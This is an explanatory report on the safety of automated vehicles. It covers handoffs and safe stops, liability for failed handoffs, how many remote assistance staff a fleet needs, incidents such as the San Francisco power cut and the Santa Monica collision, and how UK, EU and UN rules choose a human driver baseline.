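In the example above, suppose that one safe stop in 500 leads to a collision. With the medium threshold, drivers fail to answer about 51 requests per million miles, nearly all of them needless. The resulting stops prevent 0.9 crashes and cause 0.1, so the total falls from 3.0 to 2.2. With the low threshold, drivers fail to answer about 2,000 requests, and the resulting stops prevent 3.8 crashes but cause 4, so the car would be slightly safer without them. Safe stops make the car less dependent on its driver, but they only improve safety if the car rarely has to use them.

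The risk of one in 500 would vary with the place, the traffic and how long the car stays there. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress that a minimal risk condition is the least risky state available at the time, and is not necessarily safe. They list nearly 30 reasons why a car might stop, including sensor faults, sudden ice and passengers' behaviour. A car that stopped because its driver was asleep can set off again once the driver is alert, but one with a broken sensor may need a tow truck.

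Existing rules barely cover this stage. Kröger and Brettin note that under European Union rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave its stopping place only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. The rules do not specify how to weigh the danger of staying in the lane against that of moving a partly broken car. Someone who has just failed to respond to ten seconds of alarms may not be fit to make that decision, and help from remote staff also has difficulties.

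SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that Regulation 185 also does not define an unsafe stopping place or require makers to report a stop in one. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes guidance that cars should aim for a safe location when they leave their operating domain, whether or not they have a fallback user. In July 2026 the experts drafting the guidance postponed deciding how to treat collisions to which the stopping place may have contributed. Until they decide, a maker could record where its cars stop and count any collision that follows in the system's own harm rate.

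### Why Mercedes and BMW dropped Level 3

In 2026 the two carmakers offering Level 3 in Germany left it out of their revised flagship models. BMW cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW's system cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant in traffic jams. Mercedes, whose system could drive at up to 95 km/h, dropped it from the revised S-Class because of low interest.

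Level 3 also needs expensive hardware. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* mentions the cost of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. BMW is going back to a Level 2 system, which costs €1,450 in another of its models. This system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but they have to keep watching the road.

These reasons are commercial and are not evidence that handoffs are unsafe, though the time a handoff takes may be part of the commercial problem. A car that has to wait ten seconds and then stop needs much less road in slow traffic, so handoffs are easiest to support at the speeds where they are least useful to customers. The change is also not clearly safer, since buyers of the Level 2 system have to supervise it continuously at more than twice the speed.

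Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* describes the German withdrawal as being for the time being, and other makers are still working on such systems:

- General Motors plans to introduce a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. Large SUVs and pickups would follow, with no date announced.
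- Volkswagen has permission to test Level 3 on roads in the Chinese city of Hefei, as Vimal (2026), in *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3 autonomous driving trials in China*, reports. It aims to deliver the technology in the second half of 2027, according to China Daily's *VW targets rollout of L3 capabilities in China in 2027* (2026).
- BYD is testing Level 3 cars on Chinese motorways at up to 120 km/h. Matta, in *BYD gegen Mercedes*, reports that the licence covers only test drives and that one BYD manager thinks a launch around 2028 is conceivable.

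If these systems reach customers at motorway speeds, they will test the handoff in much harder conditions than BMW's traffic-jam system did.

### Who answers for a failed handoff

When a handoff fails and someone gets hurt, the person in the driver's seat is the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and its maker. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, where operators had to make sense of confusing automated systems in an emergency.

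The Uber crash in Tempe fits the pattern. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she had been watching her phone. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person's attention and to limit the car's automatic braking, and she had no say in either decision.

The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. Britain has put much of this idea into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge" for a person who is in a position to control an authorised car while it drives itself. This person cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, including for speeding or dangerous driving, and a company answers to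 the regulator instead. The user keeps other duties, such as making sure the car is insured. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victims of a crash that a self-driving car causes, and can then try to recover the money from the maker.

The immunity ends when the transition period after the car's request to take over runs out. The user is then responsible for the driving again, whether or not they have responded, so a time budget that is too short for slow drivers exposes them to prosecution as well as to a crash. The British government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

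Where no such law applies, a court may divide the blame. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed the driver, who was overriding the car's speed control with his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

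Tesla appealed. On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. If the court applied that limit to the $43 million, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million. The attorneys general argued that excessive damages discourage useful innovation. A Florida bill to restrict the liability of companies that make driver assistance systems had stalled in March.

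The verdict shows that a maker can be liable even when the driver of a Level 2 car plainly neglected his duty to watch the road. But it is only one jury's decision. A Level 3 driver who was reading when the car failed to alert them to take over would have a stronger defence, because the maker had told them they did not need to watch the road.

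## Using remote staff as fallback

A driverless taxi that stops in front of a fallen tree has nobody on board who can take over, but its operator can connect it to someone in an office. In remote driving, that person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time while watching video from the car. In remote assistance, they answer queries from the car or suggest a path, and the car still drives itself.

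Delay in remote driving means that the person steers by a picture that is already out of date. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven American companies by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels four metres in that time at 30 mph, but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph. Tesla lets its staff drive a robotaxi remotely as a last resort, from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

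### What remote staff can rescue

Remote assistance works when the car has already stopped safely. Motional, a robotaxi developer, describes a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup area. The car stops and sends a proposed plan to a remote agent, who approves it or suggests another, such as changing lanes twice to get around the blockage. The car then carries out the manoeuvre only if its sensors show a clear path. Because the car is already stopped, a 30-second wait for the agent's reply only delays the passenger.

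A remote agent has no time to help when a collision is one second away. Waymo's typical delay is 150 milliseconds each way, so the signals alone take 0.3 seconds. The agent would have 0.7 seconds to understand an unfamiliar scene and respond, far less than drivers sitting in the car typically need just to take over. Waymo's agents also don't watch the cars between requests, so they would not see a silent failure developing. The company told Senator Markey that its requests aren't designed to help avoid collisions.

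In a crash, remote staff usually get involved after the collision, as happened in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

For urgent hazards, the car has to meet the safety target without counting on remote staff. Remote staff can still reduce the harm from cars that stop in bad places, since a car stopped in a traffic lane for two minutes is less dangerous than one stopped for forty. An operator therefore needs a limit on how long its cars stay stopped in the road as well as a target for crashes.

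### How many staff a fleet needs

The waiting time depends mainly on how busy the staff are. The load is the average number of agents occupied at any moment:

Load = requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each car in a fleet of 1,000 needs help once an hour and each request takes an agent 1.2 minutes. That is enough work to occupy 1,000 × 1.2 ÷ 60 = 20 agents full time. But 20 agents would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly. When several come at once, some have to wait, and the team has no spare time to clear the backlog.

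Call centres have the same problem and use a standard formula for it:

Average wait = C × h ÷ (s − a)

Here a is the load, s is the number of agents on duty and h is the average time per request. C is the probability that a new request finds every agent busy, which planners calculate from a and s with the Erlang C formula. As the number of agents falls towards the load, s − a shrinks towards zero and the wait grows without limit.

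| Agents on duty | Share of their time in use | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67% | 2% | 0.2 seconds |
| 25 | 80% | 21% | 3 seconds |
| 23 | 87% | 42% | 10 seconds |
| 22 | 91% | 57% | 20 seconds |
| 21 | 95% | 76% | 55 seconds |

Cutting the team from 30 to 25 adds about three seconds to the average wait, while cutting it from 22 to 21 adds 35 seconds. A sensible operator might choose 25. Keeping 25 people on duty day and night would take at least 105 employees working 40-hour weeks.

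If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and each moving car needs help ten times an hour, the fleet could produce 10,000 requests an hour. That is enough work for 200 agents, but 25 agents can answer only 1,250. If every car stops until it gets an answer, half the fleet is stationary within about five minutes. The queue levels off only because stopped cars send no new requests. By then, 125 cars are moving, 25 are getting help and 850 are waiting for about 41 minutes each.

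To keep waits short, the operator would need seven or eight times its normal staff almost at once. It could withdraw cars instead, but 25 agents can support only about 150 cars at this rate of requests. It would have to park six cars in seven, and those cars would have to park without asking for help. The cheapest remedy is to reduce requests. If the software could handle nine in ten of the dark junctions without asking an agent, the load would return to 20.

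Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently, so larger fleets appear to need fewer agents per car. One team serving 3,000 cars could keep the average wait at three seconds with about 67 agents, while three separate teams would need 75 in total. But a power cut affects every car in a city at once, and a team sized for independent requests has few spare agents.

### The San Francisco power cut

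On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the requests as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars.

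According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, some traffic lights were out from noon without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests to remote staff began to far exceed their usual volume, and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it.

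These figures only approximate the queue, because ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. The 1,593 figure counts stops, not cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted each stop as a separate car.

Emergency services also had to wait on hold. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one waited 53 minutes, according to The Voice of San Francisco. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires.

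Two things probably made the backlog harder to clear. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports, so cars needed more help just as their connection to remote staff became less reliable. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, and Stanford CIS points out that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

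Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension, which supports his view. Waymo told the city's supervisors that it had waited so that riders could reach their destinations.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. This is the cheap remedy from the example, but it works only for power cuts. At the supervisors' hearing in March 2026, the company would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

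Other causes have stalled cars since then. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars stopped in the crowds before San Francisco's fireworks, and several ran out of battery, which more remote agents could not have fixed. Tow trucks could not get through the traffic, and nobody cleared the cars for two hours, according to The New York Times' *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) describes police and company staff going out to deal with them. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that more than 100 vehicles stopped and that China then suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles. An operator that plans for surges should therefore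 rehearse several kinds, including a loss of its own network, and should count tow trucks and drivers as well as remote agents.

### What the companies disclose

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the fullest staffing figures. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Half of the agents work in the Philippines, but the team that handles collisions and deals with the police is entirely in the United States. In their replies to Senator Markey, Tesla, Zoox and the other companies described where their staff work and what they are allowed to do, but did not publish comparable numbers.

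| Company | Where remote staff work | Remote driving | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Only the 2 mph tool | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not given |
| Zoox | Several US centres | No | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 ms to the staff, 80 ms back |
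| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Aurora (trucks) | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | No | Not given |

The senator's staff treat the longer delays as a serious risk, which they would be if people were driving the cars remotely. But a tenth of a second matters little to a stationary car that may spend minutes in a queue.

All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need help, which is the more important number. Waymo's staffing does limit how high its rate could be. If each request took one minute and all 70 agents were busy day and night, they could answer about 700,000 requests a week. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, so agents could be answering at most one request every six miles. Unless the average request takes less than a minute, the true rate must be lower, because agents take breaks and some must be free for new requests.

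Waymo says that replies take "a matter of seconds" on average, and that its cars resolve most requests themselves before an agent answers. But the average could stay low even if many replies took far longer on one evening. If a million requests wait five seconds and another thousand wait 20 minutes, the average rises only to 6.2 seconds. A regulator would learn more from the longest waits, or from the average in the worst hour of the year.

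Companies also differ in what they do when staff fall behind. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and, if necessary, keeps the load below capacity by making fewer robotaxis available. At the trucking company Aurora, if nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). That works where there is somewhere to pull off, but a car in the middle of a dark junction may not have that option.

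### When the advice is wrong

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as the law requires, and sent a remote agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus, but the Waymo car had been the first vehicle to stop and would have stayed there without the agent's answer.

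Operators reply that their vehicles can reject bad advice. Waymo has published a video in which a car delays taking a route suggested by a remote agent because a cyclist is about to enter it. This safeguard works only when the car can check the advice itself, as it could by detecting the cyclist. In Austin, the car requested help because its software could not confidently identify what its sensors detected, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

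Wrong answers like this one count toward N, the harm from handoffs. The fleet in the staffing example sends 24,000 requests a day, so even an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce two or three wrong answers daily. Most would be harmless, but an operator should know how many concern children, railway crossings or emergency scenes.

For those questions, the operator could require two agents to agree before the car moves. If one request in ten needed a second opinion, the load in the example would rise from 20 to 22, and two more agents would keep the average wait at about three seconds. The second opinion would help less if both agents saw the same unclear video. The operator could also mix recorded scenes with known answers into the agents' requests, as airport security does with fake weapons, to measure how often agents are wrong. Measuring this matters most where the vehicle proposes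 a plan and the agent only has to approve it.

### Rules on remote operation

California's updated rules of April 2026 require remote drivers and remote assistants to have training and a valid driving licence. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that a foreign licence counts, so Waymo can keep using staff in the Philippines. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that a company must direct its cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message, and that the department can now restrict fleet size.

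The 30-second limit covers requests from officials but not from the cars themselves. The new reporting rules have a similar gap, because companies must report a car stuck in a traffic lane only if a person has to retrieve it or drive it away. A car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes before remote staff answer its request doesn't count, and more than 96% of the long stops during the power cut wouldn't count either. The state's Public Utilities Commission has a more useful measure, which counts every stop of two minutes or more in which a car needs outside help to continue.

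German law specifies in more detail how the vehicle and the person should divide the work. Since 2021 it has required driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor" who can switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. If a manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and stop safely instead. A separate ordinance allows remote driving for a five-year trial period that began in December 2025.

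Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the licensed operator, responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey when a car has no user-in-charge. Staff who only answer requests would miss failures that a car doesn't report, so the operator would also need a way to monitor its cars.

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set requirements for where remote staff work, their qualifications, connection delay and company reporting.

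## Choosing which human the system must beat

When a child runs into the road a second ahead of a driverless car, a remote operator can't react in time to help, so the car has to meet the safety target alone. Makers and regulators usually define that target by comparison with a human driver. Drivers differ so much that the choice of human baseline can double or halve the number of crashes the target allows.

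Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that people crash twice per million miles on average. Suppose also that sober, attentive people drive 90% of those miles and crash once per million, while drunk, drowsy or distracted people drive the other 10% and crash 11 times per million (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2). A machine that crashes twice per million miles matches the average driver but crashes twice as often as sober, attentive drivers. Whether it makes the roads safer depends on whom it replaces. It prevents nine crashes for every million miles it takes over from the drunk, drowsy or distracted group, but adds one for every million it takes over from sober, attentive taxi drivers.

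Five baselines are in use or under discussion:

| Baseline | What the machine is compared with | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | The crash rate of everyone on the road, drunk and distracted drivers included | A machine that is worse than most drivers on most trips |
| Careful and competent driver | How an attentive, unimpaired, skilled person would drive | Crashes that such a person could not have avoided |
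| Simulated attentive driver | A computer model's response to the same emergency | Bad choices before the emergency, such as approaching too fast |
| Reasonable driver, crash by crash | What a court would expect of a driver in that particular crash | Crashes beyond human ability that a machine could have avoided |
| Driver who never causes a crash | A record with no crashes at fault | Crashes that others cause, even if a good driver would have seen them coming |

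The average driver is the easiest benchmark to measure, because police and insurers record everybody's crashes, but it is also the least popular. *Summary of responses and next steps* (2026), from Britain's Department for Transport, reports that when the department asked for views in 2025, several respondents argued that this benchmark would entrench an unambitious standard. They pointed out that people expect more of trains and aircraft, where the system is responsible for safety. An average also includes people who break the law. Five human drivers passed the stopped school bus in Austin on the same morning as the Waymo car, but that excuses Waymo only if the baseline includes drivers like them.

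The crash rate of careful and competent drivers has to be estimated. A police report may record that a driver was drunk, but nobody logs how many miles people drive sober and alert. Regulators therefore tend to describe how a careful and competent driver behaves instead of specifying a crash rate.

A baseline of a driver who never causes a crash can be less strict than it sounds, because it depends on how people assign fault. If a driverless car brakes hard for a plastic bag and a van runs into the back of it, the van's driver will usually get the blame. The driverless car could do this every week and still have no at-fault crashes on its record.

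### Comparing like with like

Whichever human driver a maker chooses as the benchmark, the system and the human have to be compared on the same kind of driving. Suppose people crash four times per million miles on city streets and once per million on motorways. If they drive equal distances on each, their average is 2.5. A robotaxi that drives only in the city and crashes three times per million miles would look worse than that average, even though it is safer than the human drivers around it. The same average would make a motorway system that crashes twice per million miles look safer than people, when its crash rate is double theirs on motorways.

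The human baseline should also match the rest of the system's operating domain. If a taxi service suspends its cars in heavy rain, the human figures should leave out rainy hours too. Otherwise the software gets credit for avoiding conditions that people had to drive in.

Newer vehicles can also make the driving software look safer than it is. Robotaxis are mostly recent models, which brake better and protect their occupants better than old cars. Many recent models also have automatic emergency braking, which was associated with fewer claims in the insurance data described earlier. A buyer who wants to know what the driving software adds should compare it with people driving cars of a similar age. This made little difference for Waymo. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles consultation* (2026) cites insurance research in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage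 claims than the overall driving population and 86% fewer than recent models.

Robotaxis can have fewer injuries per mile than human-driven cars even if they crash just as often, because a robotaxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least the driver. A fair comparison would count injuries to people outside the car separately.

### How Waymo simulates an attentive driver

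Waymo has built a model of a driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Its researchers call it NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict". It produces a comparison in six steps:

1. The researchers reconstruct an emergency, including the position and speed of everyone involved at each moment.
2. They replace the car with one driven by the simulated person, starting from the same place at the same speed.
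3. They work out when the scene stops matching what a driver would expect. A car ahead that slows gradually is ambiguous for a while, but a child stepping out from behind a parked vehicle is a surprise almost at once.
4. From the timing of that surprise, they estimate when an attentive person would react. They fitted this part of the model to recordings of real drivers in crashes and near-crashes.
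5. They simulate the braking or swerving that follows, and note whether the car still hits anything and at what speed.
6. They compare the result with what Waymo's software did, or would do, in the same emergency. Injury statistics can turn the two impact speeds into two probabilities of serious injury.

In 2022 Waymo applied this method to reconstructed fatal crashes from Arizona. It replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with either the simulated driver or its own software. The simulated driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and the software avoided 75%.

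This is much harder to beat than the average driver, since no real person pays attention all the time. It can also be used to judge a single crash, without waiting for millions of miles of data. But the comparison is only meaningful once an emergency has begun. If the software turns across the path of a van because it misjudged the gap, an attentive person would probably have waited and avoided the emergency. A maker has to separately count the emergencies its own software creates, or a car could score well by responding skillfully to emergencies it caused.

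### The child in Santa Monica

The crash near a Santa Monica school, where a remote agent called the emergency services, shows how much a comparison with a human driver depends on when it starts. At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl was crossing 24th Street in the middle of the block. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, the Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned the corner.

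In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo reports that one of its cars hit a girl who came out from behind a tall SUV. It says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Using a model, Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so on this comparison the software did much better than an attentive driver.

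If the software and the modelled human both brake at a constant 8 metres per second squared, the software hits the girl at 6 mph rather than 14 because it started braking about a quarter of a second sooner. An error of a tenth of a second in the modelled reaction time would change the human's speed to roughly 12 or 16 mph. The software would still hit her at a much lower speed, but the size of its advantage is less certain than a single figure suggests.

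The starting speed matters more. Waymo compared the drivers "in this same situation", which presumably means the simulated person was also driving at 17 mph. Critics object that a careful driver might have slowed down before the girl appeared. NHTSA's notice opening its investigation gives reasons to slow down, describing a street near a school during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

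By a rough calculation, a driver with ordinary reactions who had slowed to 10 mph would have done better than Waymo's software did from 17 mph. Under constant braking, a given distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. The simulated driver braked from 17 mph to 14 mph, a reduction of 17² − 14² = 93. Braking over the same distance from 10 mph would have reduced the square of the speed to 100 − 93 = 7, giving an impact speed of less than 3 mph. The driver would probably have stopped in time, because a slower car also covers less ground before its driver reacts.

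The software would also have benefited from a lower speed. Its braking reduced the square of the car's speed by at least 17² − 6² = 253, so the same braking from 15 mph, whose square is 225, would have stopped the car before it reached her. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the car was probably exceeding the 15 mph school-zone limit moments before the crash, but also reports that investigators found no evidence of speeding.

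The NTSB's preliminary findings in March confirmed that the car detected the girl and braked heavily, but the board had not yet determined the probable cause. NHTSA is assessing whether the software was cautious enough given the children, the crossing guard and the double-parked cars, EVMagz reports.

The street outside a school at drop-off time is one of the few places where most people would accept the delay of a car driving slower than 17 mph. Waymo's defenders can fairly say that 17 mph is already slow, and that a car cannot crawl past every parked vehicle in a city. Nolte and colleagues make the general point that developers have to balance caution against mobility. A maker who uses an attentive-driver model should run it at several approach speeds, including the speed a careful driver would have chosen. If the modelled human does better than the software only at the lower speeds, the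 maker should work on getting the software to slow down earlier, not brake faster.

### Judging each crash by what a reasonable driver would have done

Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen would judge driverless cars one crash at a time. They accept that fleet-wide statistics are useful for assessing safety over the long term, but consider them weak support for a decision to put cars on the road now. A lower fleet-wide total can also hide a shift of risk onto vulnerable people.

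Their test applies to each loss that an automated vehicle causes. A court would ask how an attentive, unimpaired "reasonable human driver" would have tried to reduce the risk in the same circumstances. If the vehicle did less than that, its maker would be liable for the way it drove, just as a negligent driver would be. Otherwise, the maker would owe nothing for the driving.

The Tempe crash would be an easy case under this test, because an attentive driver would probably have had time to prevent it. A good crash rate elsewhere would not have helped Uber. In Santa Monica, the speed at which a reasonable driver would have approached would matter, so Waymo's 14 mph figure would be relevant but not decisive.

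Makers may feel that the test gives them no credit for the crashes they prevent. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 200, and a reasonable driver would have avoided 30 of the 100. The maker would be liable for those 30 even though it had halved the total. Human drivers get no such credit either, and someone who runs over a cyclist can't use ten years of safe driving as a reason not to pay damages. Koopman and Widen also want developers to have a continuing reason to remove negligent driving from their software.

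The test is harder to apply when people disagree about what a reasonable driver would have done. One jury might expect 10 mph outside the school and another might accept 17. People who know a child was behind the SUV will also more readily say the driver should have expected one. The maker holds most of the recordings, so an injured person needs access to them and an expert to interpret them.

A human standard can also be too low for a machine. If a car's radar could detect a pedestrian in fog that no person could see through, a maker whose software ignored the signal would still meet the reasonable-driver standard. A court rules only after somebody has been hurt, often years later, by which time thousands of cars may have been running the same software. The test therefore works best as a check on individual failures after launch, and a regulator needs another way to decide whether to allow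 the cars on the road.

### The standard in UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum approved Regulation 185 and a companion set of rules, Global Technical Regulation 26. As a general concept, Regulation 185 requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver".

The two instruments take effect in different ways. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, when the period for objections closes. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement, which also includes the United States. A country that votes for a global regulation undertakes to put it through its own law-making process, and carmakers there have no new duty until that process ends. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the American representative at a January 2026 meeting planned to publish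 the draft for public comment, and the Chinese representative described a national regulation that builds on it with more detailed provisions.

Neither text gives a crash rate for the competent and careful driver, and draft guidance leaves that to manufacturers. In the version summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a manufacturer explains how it determined what such a driver would do and how it applied the concept, taking account of national differences. It may use a reference driver, such as a simulated one, a list of behaviours, or both, and the guidance does not presume that any approach is better than another. The UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

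This freedom makes sense while nobody knows which method works best, but it lets two makers claim the same standard after passing tests of very different difficulty. An approval authority should at least ask each maker which human crashes it left out of its data and what approach speed its reference driver would have chosen.

### Britain's choice of behaviours over statistics

Britain has argued about the choice of driver more openly than most countries. In a joint report of 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission described three options they had consulted on:

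- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest, and the commissions left the choice to ministers. When the government later proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

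The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to aim for safety equivalent to or higher than that of careful and competent drivers. It also requires roads to be safer with automated vehicles than without them, which is a form of positive risk balance because total harm has to fall. The Department for Transport's draft principles of June 2026 set "equivalent" as the minimum standard.

The department gave three main reasons for not setting a higher standard. Nobody had defined a measurable one. Many of the behaviours that respondents associated with a higher standard, such as spotting hazards early, were already part of careful driving. A stricter British rule would also add to the UN requirements, which the department expected to delay the vehicles and their safety benefits.

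That last argument depends on how large the benefits are. The department relies largely on Waymo's American results, and acknowledges that they may not hold for other companies or for British roads. If the first cars to arrive are much less safe than Waymo's, a delay would cause fewer deaths than the department assumes.

The draft has ten principles and no numerical target. Among other things, the principles require a vehicle to follow traffic law, predict hazards, adapt to the weather and interact safely with people outside it. The department rejected a target such as "x% fewer collisions" because British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some years. Crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems with their data. Collision figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

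An examiner can observe a system's behaviour before launch. British driving examiners have helped adapt their assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific standard for automated lane keeping, the skill of a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

Passing a behavioural test is weaker evidence of safety for a machine than for a person, because the test was designed for people. Someone who drives well for 40 minutes in front of an examiner can usually be trusted to recognise a lorry parked in an odd place, because they have a lifetime of experience seeing things. Software can handle every scenario in the test and still mistake that lorry for a bridge. The annual review of crashes that the Act requires therefore has to provide the evidence that the test doesn't.

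Principle 10 says that any human data a maker uses must come from comparable places and circumstances, and must represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A comparison with the average driver in Phoenix would not be enough.

The principles do not cover the handoff back to a user-in-charge, which the department leaves to other parts of the regulatory framework. In the harm-rate formula, they apply to F but not to N. A maker whose car relies on a user-in-charge therefore needs a second target for the handoff. The draft may have changed since the consultation, so a maker should check the current text.

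### Where European rules leave the human out

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, uses several baselines. It defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, without specifying a careful driver. But when makers set their acceptance criteria, they must take account of any available information on crashes, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art in technology.

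A footnote gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. For a vehicle that averages 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles. Makers may use another measure if they can show it leads to an equally acceptable result.

For some emergencies, the regulation sets fixed requirements instead of using a human benchmark. At speeds up to 60 km/h, a vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian is hidden from view, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The Santa Monica car, which was not subject to this rule, slowed by at least 18 km/h, so it may or may not have met that requirement. The attentive human driver in Waymo's simulation slowed by only about 5 km/h and would have failed, so in this case the European rule is stricter than a standard based on that driver.

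The regulation also requires vehicles to anticipate danger from people who are hidden from view, so approach speed again matters in the assessment, and a maker could not rely on hard braking alone.

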